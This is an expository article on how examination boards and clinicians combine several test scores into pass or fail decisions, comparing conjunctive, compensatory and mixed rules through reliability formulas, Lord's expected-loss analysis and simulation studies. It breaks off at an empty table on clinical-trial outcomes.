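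Tindal (2026), in *Reliability of Composite Scores for easyCBM® Reading*, estimated the reliability of a composite score from tests that schools use to find children who need help with reading, from kindergarten to eighth grade. The composite is an equal average of three measures. Tindal used Charles Mosier's 1943 formula, which reduces to the one above when the components are equally reliable. The composite's reliability ranged from 0.84 to 0.97, depending on the grade and the time of year. Tindal also correlated scores from neighbouring testing periods, and the median was 0.85. Children's uneven progress counts as error in these correlations, so they would probably be lower than the formula's estimates even if the formula were perfectly accurate.

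The formula can also overestimate reliability. Like Mosier's, it assumes that errors on different components are unrelated. If one examiner marks all four papers and is generous to a particular candidate, the scores agree for a reason unrelated to ability, and the formula counts that agreement as true score. Suppose the observed correlation is 0.4 but 0.1 of it comes from shared error. The formula still gives 0.86, while the actual reliability is 0.73. *Estimating the Reliability of Composite Scores* (He, 2009), a review for England's examinations regulator, reports that a related measure also overestimates reliability when errors are positively correlated.

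Boards can also raise a composite's reliability by giving more weight to the more reliable components, which He lists as a standard method. When the components are unrelated, this can badly distort what the composite measures. If a multiple-choice paper has a reliability of 0.9 and an uncorrelated practical test has 0.5, equal weights give a composite reliability of 0.70. Giving the practical test no weight raises it to 0.90, the highest value any weighting can reach, but the score then ignores practical skill.

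### More boundaries to be close to

Each separate cut score adds a boundary that a candidate can be close to. Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021) argue in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores* that this makes decisions less trustworthy as the number of cut scores grows.

In their example, the cut score on each scale is one standard deviation below the mean. With one scale, 84% of people pass. With two uncorrelated scales, about 70% pass both. They call people "unreliably classified" if their scores are within 0.2 standard deviations of the line between passing and failing. With two scales, this line forms a right angle. Someone barely above the cut on one scale and far below it on the other isn't near the line, because they clearly fail.

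In the simulated samples, the share of people near the line rose from about 9% with one scale to 16% with two uncorrelated scales. With two scales correlated at 0.85, it was only 10%, because such scales are almost equivalent to one. The exact figures are 9.7%, 16.2% and 11.8%, so correlation lowers the share a little less than the samples suggest.

Kroc and Olvera Astivia go on to say that, with enough scales, virtually everyone will be unreliably classified. That doesn't follow from this example. If we keep adding uncorrelated scales with the same cut score and the same band of 0.2, we get:

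| Number of scales | Pass | Near the line, out of everyone | Near the line, out of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 10% | 6% |
| 2 | 71% | 16% | 12% |
| 6 | 35% | 24% | 32% |
| 10 | 18% | 20% | 48% |
| 20 | 3% | 8% | 73% |

The share of all test-takers who are near the line peaks at about 24% and then falls, because by then most people fail at least one scale by a wide margin. The claim does hold for those who pass, since a growing share of them only just passed at least one scale.

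The paper also proves a theorem about a slightly different situation, in which each scale has an upper and a lower limit and a person belongs to the normal group if all their scores are within the limits. With two scales the limits form a rectangle, and with more they form a box. The box contains an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere centred on the average person, which includes everyone whose scores are within a fixed distance of the average after allowing for correlations. The theorem is that as the number of scales grows, the share of the people in the box who are also in the ellipsoid falls to zero, so nearly everyone in the box is in its corners.

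The theorem assumes that the scores follow a multivariate normal distribution (a joint bell curve), that the limits neither shrink towards zero nor grow without bound, and that every correlation stays below some fixed value less than 1. With four scales and limits two standard deviations from the mean, about 25% of the people in the box are in its corners. With ten scales, this rises to about half when the correlations are 0.9 and about 90% when they are zero. Kroc and Olvera Astivia treat the people in the corners as unreliably classified. They add, without a separate proof, that the same conclusions hold for ordinary pass marks with no upper limit.

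I don't think the theorem supports as much as they want it to. The ellipsoid measures how far people are from the average, not how close they are to a limit. Someone who scores one standard deviation above the mean on ten uncorrelated scales has a combined distance of about 3.2, well outside an ellipsoid with a radius of 2. Yet each score is one standard deviation inside the limit, and few would be surprised if a retest put this person in the same group.

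Measurement error doesn't appear in the theorem, and if the scores contain no error, nobody is misclassified, however many scales there are. The band of 0.2 in the simpler example has a similar problem, because it matches the typical error of a test only if the test has a reliability of 0.96. The theory paper has a reliability of 0.84, which makes the typical error twice as large, so many people outside the band could also get the wrong result. Kroc and Olvera Astivia say that the band's exact width doesn't matter for their point, but it matters a great deal for the number of errors. A board also can't work out from the share of people near the line how many of them are false passes and how many are false fails.

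### Lowering every cut score to keep the pass rate

Kroc and Olvera Astivia recommend setting cut scores jointly, taking the correlations into account. The simplest way is to lower every cut score until the examination passes as many people as before. The table shows the changes needed to keep the overall pass rate at 84% when the parts are uncorrelated. The last column assumes perfect measurement, so its figures are not due to luck.

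| Number of parts | Cut score on each part (standard deviations below the mean) | Near the line, out of everyone | Passers who miss the original standard on at least one part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 1.39 | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | 1.83 | 13% | 50% |
| 10 | 2.12 | 15% | 79% |

With five parts, lowering the cut scores reduces the share of people near the line from 24% to 13%. But half of those who pass then score below the original cut score on at least one part. If the original cut scores marked the level a practitioner needs on each part, all of these passes are false, and better tests won't help. They aren't errors if the board chose those cut scores only because they produced an acceptable pass rate.

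Correlation between the parts makes the adjustment smaller. If two parts correlate at 0.85, the cut scores only have to go down to about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, rather than the 1.39 needed when the parts are uncorrelated.

The two candidates from the start of this section show the effect of the same adjustment when scores contain error. To reduce the competent candidate's failure rate from 22.6% to 5%, the board has to give them a 99% chance of passing each of the five parts. With an error of 4 points, that means lowering every cut score by about 2.7 points. The deficient candidate's chance of passing the weak part then rises from 30% to 56%, and their chance of passing the examination from 24% to 54%. A board could instead make the score required on one part depend on the scores on the others.

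## Which rule is best when scores contain error

A board can make the score required on one part of an exam depend on the other scores and still hold that candidates need every skill. Frederic Lord, who worked on the mathematics of testing at the Educational Testing Service, studied how measurement error changes the best passing region, meaning the set of score combinations that should pass. In *Cutting scores and errors of measurement* (Lord, 1962), he concluded that the arguments for separate cut scores don't apply in theory when the tests contain error. Even if every doctor needs two skills, requiring a passing score on each of two tests is not the most accurate way to find the doctors who have both.

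### A narrow pass on both tests

We can see why using just the standard model of random error, which *Human Judgments Considered as Fallible Measures*, a 1962 conference paper, also uses. Suppose two tests measure unrelated skills, each test has a reliability of 0.8, their errors are independent, and all scores follow bell curves. A candidate is competent if both true scores are at or above the mean. We measure observed scores in standard deviations from the mean, so the conjunctive rule has a cut score of 0 on each test.

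A candidate with an observed score of x probably has a true score closer to the mean, because high scores are partly good luck and low scores partly bad luck. The best estimate is 0.8x. The candidate's actual true score varies around this estimate with a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. The chance that it is at least 0 is therefore Φ(0.8x / 0.4), or Φ(2x), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. Since the two skills are unrelated, the chance of meeting both standards with observed scores x and y is

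q = Φ(2x) × Φ(2y)

Now take two candidates. Carla scores 0.05 on both tests, and David scores −0.05 on the first and 2 on the second.

| Candidate | Meets first standard | Meets second standard | Meets both | Conjunctive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla (0.05, 0.05) | 54% | 54% | 29% | Pass |
| David (−0.05, 2) | 46% | Almost 100% | 46% | Fail |

If the standard deviation is 10 points, Carla passed each test by half a point and David failed one by half a point. The conjunctive rule passes Carla and fails David, but David is much more likely to be competent because only one of his skills is in serious doubt, while both of hers are.

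The contrast grows with the number of tests. Someone who scores 0.05 on five such tests has less than a 5% chance of meeting all five standards, while someone who scores −0.05 on one and 2 on the other four still has a 46% chance.

### The expected-loss rule

Whether either of them should pass depends on how bad each kind of error is. The *expected loss* of a decision is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the cost of that error. Passing a candidate has an expected loss of (1 − q) × the cost of a false pass, and failing them has an expected loss of q × the cost of a false fail. The board does best to pass the candidate when

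q ≥ cost of a false pass / (cost of a false pass + cost of a false fail)

If the two errors are equally bad, the required chance is 50%, and both Carla and David should fail. If a false fail is one and a half times as bad as a false pass, the required chance falls to 40%, so David should pass and Carla should still fail. If a false fail is three times as bad, it falls to 25% and both should pass. No weighting of the two errors justifies passing Carla and failing David.

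The conjunctive rule can't be the best one here, because its decisions imply contradictory views of how bad a false fail is compared with a false pass. It passes someone who is barely above both cut scores and has about a 25% chance of being competent, which makes sense only if a false fail is at least about three times as bad as a false pass. But it also fails someone who is barely below one cut score but superb on the other test, and who has almost a 50% chance of being competent. That makes sense only if a false fail is hardly worse than a false pass.

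The argument depends on the assumption that every false pass is equally harmful. If passing someone who lacks the first skill is far more harmful than passing someone who lacks the second, the board needs to weight the two errors separately, and David's near miss on the first test matters more.

### A curve in place of a corner

On a graph of the two scores, the conjunctive rule passes everyone above and to the right of a right-angled corner. The expected-loss rule replaces the corner with a curve along which q is constant. Here are some points on the curve for a required chance of 40%:

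| Score on one test | Score needed on the other |
|---|---|
| −0.13 | No score is enough |
| −0.10 | 0.83 |
| −0.05 | 0.56 |
| 0 | 0.42 |
| 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | −0.11 |

A good score on one test makes up for a slight weakness on the other, but only down to about −0.13 standard deviations, or −1.3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. An ordinary average has no such limit.

If the two errors are equally serious, the curve lies entirely inside the corner, so anyone below either cut score fails. A candidate with the same score on both tests needs at least 0.27 to pass. Measurement error can therefore be a reason to make a conjunctive rule stricter, although critics of conjunctive rules usually cite it as a reason for leniency.

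Better tests bring the curve closer to the corner. For tests with reliability r, the 2 in the formula for q becomes √(r / (1 − r)), which grows without limit as r approaches 1. With a required chance of 40%, the results are:

| Reliability of each test | Lowest score that the other test can offset | Score needed if both are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.8 | −0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | −0.08 | 0.11 |
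| 0.99 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

With perfect tests, the conjunctive rule is exactly right for a conjunctive standard.

The conclusion doesn't depend on one particular model of error. In *Cutting Scores and Errors of Measurement—A Second Case* (1962), Lord repeated the analysis with a different mathematical model and reached the same conclusions.

### How much accuracy a board gains

The improvement is small when the two skills are unrelated. This table shows roughly how many of the 1,000 candidates in the example each rule misclassifies, given that 250 are competent. The last three rules use the settings that produce the fewest errors.

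| Rule | Candidates misclassified per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Conjunctive, cut scores at 0 | 137 |
| Conjunctive, cut scores at 0.09 | 134 |
| Curved boundary | 132 |
| Compensatory, average of at least 0.57 | 163 |

Replacing the conjunctive rule's corner with Lord's curve prevents about five errors, and raising both cut scores slightly prevents three of them. An average does much worse than either, because it passes people who are excellent at one skill and incompetent at the other. People who dislike conjunctive rules can sometimes use Lord's result to argue against them, but it doesn't support averaging unrelated skills when the standard requires both.

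The second row also shows that the best cut score for a test used alone may not be the best one when the board combines it with others. Ben-Yashar, Nitzan and Vos (2006) make this argument about hiring in *Comparison of optimal cutoff points for single and multiple tests*. An employer might, for example, accept applicants who pass a majority of several tests. Ben-Yashar and colleagues choose the cut scores and the combination rule together to maximize expected benefit. Kroc and Olvera Astivia similarly advise setting cut scores jointly, but they are concerned with the number of people near a boundary, not the consequences of errors.

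### When the skills are related

So far, David's excellent second score has told us nothing about his first skill. That changes if people who are good at one tend to be good at the other. Suppose the true scores have a correlation of 0.5. The best estimate of the first true score is then about

0.76 × (first score) + 0.10 × (second score)

David's chance of meeting both standards rises from 46% to 65%, while Carla's rises only from 29% to 32%. David should now pass even if the two errors are equally bad.

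The board still requires both skills, but a high score can offset a low one here because each test is evidence about the skill the other measures. The effect is modest. One extra point on the first test raises the estimate of the first skill as much as eight extra points on the second, or about 30 if both tests have a reliability of 0.95.

The same reasoning applies to tests taken at different times. Suppose a training programme admits people with an entrance test and later uses a final test to decide who has mastered the course. If the programme also uses the entrance scores in the final decision, the best rule is compensatory under mild conditions, so the required score on the final test falls as the entrance score rises. Roughly, the conditions are that higher entrance scores predict higher true scores on the final test, and that passing someone is more worthwhile the more able they are.

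With the figures above, someone who scored 2 on the entrance test needs −0.25 on the final test to have a 50% chance of having mastered the course, while someone who scored −2 needs 0.25. That may be the most accurate rule, but a student who started badly and worked hard would have good reason to complain about it.

### Base rates

The *base rate* is the share of candidates who meet the standard. In the example, half of all candidates meet each standard, so a candidate whose score is exactly at the cut has a 50% chance of being competent in that skill. If 90% meet the standard, the chance is 72%, because most low scores then come from competent people who scored below their ability. If only 10% meet it, the chance is 28%.

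A profession whose candidates are nearly all competent should set its cut score below the standard if it considers false passes and false fails equally bad. When 90% of candidates are competent, the best cut score on a single test is about 0.3 standard deviations below the standard. If training schools later admit weaker students, the same cut score on the same test will produce more false passes.

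### Three ways of combining medical tests

Doctors face a version of this problem when a patient has had several tests for one disease, and researchers who study it state explicitly how harmful each kind of error is and what base rates they assume. An important difference from licensing is that the tests all look for a single condition, so treating only when every test is positive doesn't mean requiring a patient to have several diseases. Each test also counts only as positive or negative, so the combination rule can't distinguish a barely positive result from a strongly positive one.

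*Sensitivity* is the share of ill people who test positive, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people who test negative. If the tests' errors are independent, the earlier formulas for passing every part, any one part or at least k parts also give the chance that a combination of tests is positive. Requiring every test to be positive misses more ill people but leads to fewer healthy people being treated. Requiring only one positive test does the reverse, and a majority rule falls between them.

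Tests are independent here if, among ill people, a miss by one doesn't make a miss by another more likely, and the same holds for false positives among healthy people. Böttcher, D'Orsogna and Chou (2024), in *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making*, consider this reasonable for two Covid tests that look for antibodies against different proteins, but doubtful for repeated readings of medical images, where the same reader may make the same mistake twice. Shared errors weaken both extreme rules because the second test is less likely to correct the first.

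Böttcher and Felder (2025), in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*, add the costs. They give each correctly treated patient a benefit and each healthy patient who is treated a loss. Without further testing, treatment is worthwhile when

chance of disease ≥ loss / (loss + benefit)

This is the expected-loss rule with treatment in place of passing. The value of a combination of tests is the total benefit to the ill people it identifies, minus the losses to the healthy people it flags and the cost of the tests.

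One of their examples is deciding whether to biopsy a man who may have prostate cancer. They use test figures that Vickers and colleagues published in 2013. Free-to-total PSA, a blood test, has a sensitivity of 0.91 and a specificity of 0.40. The corresponding figures are 0.51 and 0.78 for hK2, another blood test, and 0.84 and 0.34 for ultrasound. They set the cost of each blood test at 1% of the benefit of a biopsy for a man with cancer, and the cost of an ultrasound, including discomfort, at 10%, because a urologist in the earlier study said he would do at most ten ultrasounds to find one cancer.

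In that study, 26% of the men had cancer. The table applies these figures to 1,000 such men. It gives the net benefit in units of one useful biopsy, first assuming that a useful biopsy's benefit is four times the loss from an unnecessary one, and then assuming it is 1.5 times the loss.

| Biopsy if | Cancers found, out of 260 | Unnecessary biopsies, out of 740 | Net benefit at 4 to 1 | Net benefit at 1.5 to 1 |
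|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both blood tests are positive | 121 | 98 | 83 | 43 |
| PSA test is positive | 237 | 444 | 116 | −69 |
| Either blood test is positive | 249 | 509 | 108 | −104 |
| At least two of all three are positive | 228 | 369 | 62 | −92 |
| Always | 260 | 740 | 75 | −233 |

If a missed cancer is counted as 4 times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, the PSA test alone is best. If unnecessary biopsies are given more weight than this, it is better to require both tests to be positive, even though this misses more than half of the cancers. The "either positive" rule is best only in a narrow range, at a ratio of about 8 to 1. Above that, a doctor might as well skip the tests and do the biopsy.

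The majority rule would be the best at 4 to 1 if tests were free, with a net benefit of about 136. It loses more than half of this because the two blood tests often disagree, and every disagreement requires an ultrasound. (Its count of unnecessary biopsies comes from Böttcher and Felder's formula, which gives a specificity of 0.50. Their own table lists 0.55.)

The base rate has the same kind of effect as the costs. With a benefit of about 2.85 times the loss, Böttcher and Felder find that the best choice changes as follows:

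| Chance of cancer before testing | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 12% | No test and no biopsy |
| 12% to 27% | Biopsy if both blood tests are positive |
| 27% to 44% | Biopsy if the PSA test is positive |
| 44% to 63% | Biopsy if either blood test is positive |
| Above 63% | Biopsy without testing |

The tests and their accuracy are the same in every row, but a rule that works well in a clinic where a quarter of the patients have the disease can work badly for screening the public. German men aged 65 have about a 6% chance of developing prostate cancer within ten years, which puts them in the first row.

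The best rule also depends on how accurate the tests are. The three bowel cancer tests that Böttcher and Felder study are much more accurate, and requiring a majority of them to be positive gives a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 97%. Even so, the low base rate tends to favour stricter rules. For a person with a 2% chance of the disease, it is best to require positive results on both stool tests when the benefit of treatment is between about 2.3 and 20 times the loss. Below that range, a positive colonoscopy should also be required, and above it, one positive stool test is enough.

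### Objections to using the best rule

A board that adopted Lord's curve would have trouble explaining it. The board would have to tell Carla that she reached the cut score on both tests but failed because her margins were too small, while David passed despite missing one. On appeal, it would have to defend a formula that depends on estimated reliabilities and on how other candidates performed. An ordinary cut score also depends on judgement, but candidates can check whether they reached it.

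A simple rule can come close to the curve. In the example with a required chance of 40%, a mixed rule that requires an average of 0.2 and at least −0.1 on each test passes almost the same people as the curve. The board can print both numbers in the candidate handbook. A board with two reliable tests could also keep the conjunctive rule, since five errors per 1,000 candidates may be acceptable for a rule that everyone understands. This argument is weaker for an examination with many unreliable parts, where a candidate can narrowly pass every part and still be very unlikely to meet every standard.

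Patients, candidates and training schools will give very different answers about how many competent doctors it is worth failing to stop one incompetent one. This is another objection to weighing the two errors explicitly, but a board that refuses to do so still acts as if it had chosen a weighting. In 2013 the European Society of Cardiology advised against testing for stable coronary artery disease in patients whose chance of having it was below 15% or above 85%, because the usual tests are wrong about 15% of the time. Böttcher and Felder point out that this advice implies that an unnecessary treatment is exactly as bad as a missed one, which few cardiologists would say if asked directly.

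People who disagree about how bad a false pass is compared with a false fail will put the curve in different places, but they will rank Carla and David the same way if they accept the model and count all false passes as equally bad. A board could therefore agree on the ranking first and then decide how far down the list to pass candidates.

The objection about incentives is harder to answer. All of these calculations treat candidates' true scores as fixed, but the passing rule affects what people study. If a high score in pharmacology can offset a low one in communication, some students will spend less time on communication. When the skills are unrelated, they gain little from this under the curved rule, because a high score can offset a shortfall of only a point or two. They would gain far more if the rule averaged their scores.

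When the skills are related, the rule can weaken the correlation it relies on. It gives David credit on the first test because people who do well on the second have usually been good at both. Once students know this, some will concentrate on the test they find easier, and the correlation will fall. The board would therefore need to re-estimate the correlation regularly, using candidates who had studied under the new rule.

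## What simulation studies found

Researchers who simulate an examination generate the candidates' true scores, so they can count every wrong decision a rule produces. Examination boards cannot count their false passes because they never see their candidates' true scores.

### How the simulations work

Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, describe a method that works for any set of tests and any rule. It has four steps:

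1. Fit a measurement model to real scores. With the standard model of random error, this means estimating each test's average, spread and reliability, and the correlations between the tests.
2. Use the model to generate a large number of candidates, each with a true score and an observed score on every test.
3. Apply the decision rule to each candidate twice, once to the true scores and once to the observed scores.
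4. Count how often the two decisions disagree.

Suppose the computer draws a candidate with true scores of 62, 65 and 61, then adds errors of −3, 1 and 2. The observed scores are 59, 66 and 63. If the rule requires 60 on every test, this candidate passes on the true scores but fails on the observed ones, which counts as a false fail. If the rule requires an average of 60, the candidate passes on both sets of scores because the errors cancel.

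Researchers can also measure decision consistency by drawing a second set of observed scores for each candidate and comparing the two results. A rule can be consistent without being accurate. The earlier candidate with a true score of 62 on five papers passes all five only 16% of the time. Two sittings would give this candidate the same result 73% of the time, but that result would usually be an incorrect fail. In simulations with the same method, Douglas found that accuracy and consistency sometimes led to different conclusions about a rule.

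Accuracy can also be measured in more than one way, and Douglas and Mislevy consider the choice of measure centrally important. The obvious measure is the share of correct decisions, but a useless rule can score well on it. If 95% of candidates are competent and a board passes 95% of all candidates at random, it makes the right decision 90.5% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by comparing how often decisions match candidates' true competence with how often they would match by chance. It is 0 for the random board and 1 for a perfect one.

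In Douglas's simulations, the compensatory rule did well under almost all conditions. Decisions were more reliable when the tests were closely related. The effect of adding tests depended on the rule, and extra attempts had mixed effects. Yocarini reports that in the 2010 study, the conjunctive rule produced more false fails and more false passes than the compensatory rule, and the gap grew with the number of tests. More attempts led to more false passes. With three retakes, the compensatory rule produced no false fails.

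Douglas and Mislevy also applied the method to data from the GED, a set of tests for people who left school without a diploma, and Douglas judged the resulting estimates credible. The GED version introduced in 2002 had a mixed pass rule with a fairly high minimum. Candidates took five tests and needed a total of 2,250 points, an average of 450, with at least 410 on each test and a score of 2 on the essay (Faucette and Evers, 2022). Someone who scored 410 in mathematics needed an average of 460 on the other four tests.

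### Fifteen rules for first-year students

The most detailed comparison is Yocarini's simulation of the first year at a Dutch university. It started from the grades of 821 psychology students at Rotterdam on eight multiple-choice examinations. Dutch grades run from 1 to 10, and most universities require 5.5 in every course.

Yocarini varied four features of the programme:

- the number of tests: 8 or 12
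- the average correlation between tests: 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- the reliability of each test for an average student: 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8
- the number of tests a student could retake: none, one, two, three, four or all

For each of these 144 combinations, Yocarini generated 500 datasets of 2,000 students and applied 15 rules. Twelve rules required an average of 5.5, 6.0 or 6.5, with either no minimum grade or a minimum of 3, 4 or 5 in each course. The other three were conjunctive rules that required a grade of 5.5, 6.0 or 6.5 in every course.

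Here are the average results for six of the rules. The false-fail rate is the share of students meeting the standard who fail, and the false-pass rate is the share of students below the standard who pass.

| Rule | False-fail rate | False-pass rate | Share of all students misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Average of 5.5, nothing below 4 | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
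| 5.5 in every course | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Average of 6.5 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Average of 6.5, nothing below 4 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 6.5 in every course | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

At both grades, the compensatory rule fails fewer of the students who deserve to pass than the conjunctive rule does, but passes more of those who don't. It makes a quarter as many mistakes as the conjunctive rule at 5.5, but more than twice as many at 6.5 (last column).

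Retakes contribute a lot to the false-pass rate of 0.62. Yocarini assumed that a student's true grade rises by 0.5 before a retake and that the better of the two grades counts. The table shows the rates at a required grade of 5.5 when students may retake no tests and when they may retake all of them.

| Rule at 5.5 | False-fail rate, no retakes | False-fail rate, all tests | False-pass rate, no retakes | False-pass rate, all tests |
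|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.89 |
| Conjunctive | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

Retakes help the conjunctive rule most by reducing its main weakness, which is that without them it fails more than half of the students who meet its standard. Retakes help the compensatory rule little, because it already passes nearly all the students who meet its standard, and they triple its false-pass rate.

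Going from 8 tests to 12 changed the conjunctive rule's error rates roughly as the product formula predicts. At 5.5, its false-fail rate rose from 0.28 to 0.35 and its false-pass rate fell from 0.25 to 0.17. The compensatory rule's rates hardly changed.

### Why the order reverses

The total number of mistakes depends on how many students each error rate applies to. A false-pass rate of 0.62 produces few mistakes if very few students are below the standard.

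The average grade in the Rotterdam data was about 6.5. Nearly every student therefore has a true average above 5.5, but only about half have one above 6.5. Far fewer reach either grade in all their courses. The next table shows these shares for 1,000 students, estimated from Yocarini's error rates. The figures are rough because the published rates are averages over all 144 combinations.

| Rule | Students who meet the rule's standard | False fails | False passes | Total errors |
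|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 5.5 | 933 | 19 | 41 | 60 |
| 5.5 in every course | 350 | 108 | 137 | 245 |
| Average of 6.5 | 538 | 27 | 203 | 230 |
| 6.5 in every course | 86 | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The two rules with the fewest errors are also the two with the most uneven split between passing and failing students. For the rule requiring an average of 5.5, a university could pass everyone without any tests and make about 67 errors, compared with 60 using the rule. For the rule requiring 6.5 in every course, it could fail everyone and make about 86 errors, no more than it would using the rule. The low totals are therefore little evidence that either rule can distinguish students who should pass from those who should fail.

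Which rule performs better depends on the measure. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the rough figures in the table, is 0.43 for the compensatory rule and 0.47 for the conjunctive rule at 5.5, and 0.52 and 0.44 respectively at 6.5. The differences are small, but in both cases the rule with the higher kappa makes more total errors.

Douglas and Mislevy found more false passes under the conjunctive rule, while Yocarini found a lower false-pass rate. The table may also explain this apparent conflict. At 5.5, the conjunctive rule has a much lower false-pass rate than the compensatory rule (0.21 against 0.62) but over three times as many false passes (137 against 41), because many more students are below its standard.

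The same reasoning explains why raising the average correlation between courses from 0.1 to 0.7 increased the share of students misclassified by the 5.5 average from 0.03 to 0.09, even though it made the average more reliable. When the correlation is low, students' averages bunch together around 6.5 and few are near 5.5. A higher correlation spreads the averages out, so more students are close to the cut score. With a cut score of 6.5, which is already in the middle of the group, the share misclassified fell from 0.27 to 0.19.

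Correlation also narrows the gap between the two rules. At 5.5, the gap shrank from 24 percentage points to 11. Yocarini recommends allowing compensation only within groups of related courses, partly for this reason and partly because unrelated courses may not be able to substitute for each other.

### Each rule has its own target

A more basic problem with comparing these error rates is that each rule is judged by a different standard. In the third step of Douglas and Mislevy's method, the researcher applies the same rule to the true scores and the observed scores, and Yocarini's published code does this too. The conjunctive rule is therefore correct when it passes students whose true scores are good enough in every course, and the compensatory rule is correct when it passes students whose true scores are good enough on average. The error rates measure how well each rule identifies the students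 it is meant to pass, but not which rule is better at finding competent students.

In Yocarini's simulation, requiring an average of 5.5 passes about 96% of students, but only 30% to 40% truly reach 5.5 in every course. If a university believes that students need to reach 5.5 in every course, this rule wrongly passes more than half of all students, even though it seemed to misclassify only 6%. If a university only cares about the average, the conjunctive rule at 5.5 wrongly fails more than half of all students.

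A small example makes it possible to check this. Suppose 1,000 candidates take two papers, each with an error of 4 points, and fall into three groups:

- 600 strong candidates with true scores of 66 and 66
- 300 uneven candidates with true scores of 55 and 75
- 100 weak candidates with true scores of 54 and 54

The conjunctive rule requires 60 on both papers, and the compensatory rule requires an average of 60. Here are the chances of passing:

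| Candidates | Conjunctive rule | Compensatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 87% | 98% |
| Uneven | 11% | 96% |
| Weak | 0.4% | 2% |

Now count the errors under three definitions of competence.

| Who counts as competent | Errors of the conjunctive rule | Errors of the compensatory rule |
|---|---|---|
| Whoever meets the rule's own standard | 110 | 23 |
| Strong candidates only (60 on both papers) | 110 | 300 |
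| Strong and uneven candidates (average of 60) | 346 | 23 |

In the first row, the compensatory rule looks almost five times as accurate as the conjunctive rule. But if a competent candidate needs both skills, it makes nearly three times as many errors. Changing the cut score for the average wouldn't help much, because the uneven candidates have a true average of 65 and the strong ones 66.

The compensatory rule can make fewer errors even when the standard requires both skills. If there were only 50 uneven candidates and 850 strong ones, the compensatory rule would make about 64 errors and the conjunctive rule about 116. The two rules make about the same number of errors when there are about 100 uneven candidates. Below that number, averaging prevents more errors due to bad luck than it adds by passing uneven candidates. This is consistent with Lord's proof that the best rule for observed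 scores need not have the same form as the standard.

A board therefore needs to know how many of its candidates are good at one thing and bad at another, which it can estimate roughly from the correlation between tests. Simulations that score each rule against its own standard can't show a board which rule to choose, but a board that has already chosen one can use them to estimate how often each kind of error will occur.

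### Other simulations of examinations

Hambleton and Slater (1997) simulated the combination of several exercises within one test. According to Yocarini, they found that the compensatory rule was more accurate when the exercises were more closely related or contained more questions. They also found that false passes were more likely than false fails under both compensatory and mixed rules. The 5.5 average showed the same pattern, with 41 false passes and 19 false fails in 1,000.

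Van Rijn, Béguin and Verstralen (2012) studied examinations in Dutch secondary schools, where pupils take tests in many subjects. Yocarini reports that they found rules with separate requirements for single subjects misclassified a higher percentage of pupils than rules whose extra condition combined several cut scores. In Yocarini's own results, adding a minimum of 5 to a required average of 5.5 raised the share of students misclassified from 0.06 to 0.26, slightly above the share under the fully conjunctive rule. But the minimum also lowered the share of students who truly meet the standard from about 93% to somewhere near 60%, so many more cases were borderline.

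### "And", "or" and "mean" in gifted education

Schools that select pupils for gifted programmes often use several tests. McBee, Peters and Waterman (2014), in *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems*, compared "and", "or" and "mean" rules, which correspond to the conjunctive, any-one and compensatory rules. They examined each rule's errors, how many pupils it selects and how varied those pupils' abilities are.

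The number of pupils selected can differ greatly between rules even when the cut scores look the same. Suppose a school uses two tests with a correlation of 0.5 and sets the cut score on each at the 90th percentile, which is 1.28 standard deviations above the mean. Under the "mean" rule, a pupil's average across the two tests must be at least 1.28 standard deviations above the mean.

| Rule | Pupils selected per 1,000 |
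|---|---|
| "And" | 32 |
| "Mean" | 69 |
| "Or" | 168 |

The "or" rule selects five times as many pupils as the "and" rule, including some who excel at one thing but are ordinary at another. A school that switched from "and" to "or" would probably need to change its programme as well as expand it.

McBee and colleagues also simulated the state of Georgia's rules for identifying gifted pupils, which combine "and" with "or". According to Yocarini, these rules wrongly excluded more pupils than they wrongly admitted, and lower reliability and lower correlations each increased the errors. In an earlier conference version, McBee, Pan and Peters reported that Georgia's rules might perform poorly and that they had found better alternatives.

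Many schools test only the pupils whom a teacher has nominated. This is an easily overlooked conjunctive rule, in which a pupil must pass both the nomination and the test. McBee, Peters and Miller (2016), in *The Impact of the Nomination Stage on Gifted Program Identification*, found that this can push the false-fail rate above 60%. The rate can be this high even when neither the nominations nor the test is very inaccurate. If teachers nominate half of the gifted pupils and the test identifies 80% of those, the school finds 40% of its gifted pupils and misses 60%. Even with a perfect test, it would still miss the 50% who were never nominated.

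### "Any" and "all" in clinical trials

Researchers face a similar choice when they test a new medical treatment on several outcomes. *Decision-making with multiple correlated binary outcomes in clinical trials* (Kavelaars, Mulder and Kaptein, 2019) compares four rules for declaring the new treatment better. The "single" rule requires an improvement on one outcome chosen in advance, the "any" rule on at least one outcome, and the "all" rule on every outcome. The compensatory rule requires a positive weighted sum of the differences between treatments across outcomes.

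One example compares two radiation treatments for patients whose cancer has spread to the brain. One treatment irradiates the whole brain, while the other targets each tumour and may therefore cause fewer side effects. The outcomes include fatigue and cognitive functioning. A compensatory rule could favour a treatment that greatly improves cognitive functioning even if it causes slightly more fatigue, and doctors can choose weights that reflect how much each outcome matters.

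The compensatory rule can also detect an improvement that neither outcome shows clearly alone. Suppose the new treatment comes out 1.5 standard errors better on each of two outcomes. If it were really no better, chance alone would produce a result that good on any one outcome 6.7% of the time, so neither result meets the usual 5% limit. For the average of the two, the outcome depends on the correlation between their errors:

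| Correlation | Average improvement, in standard errors | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
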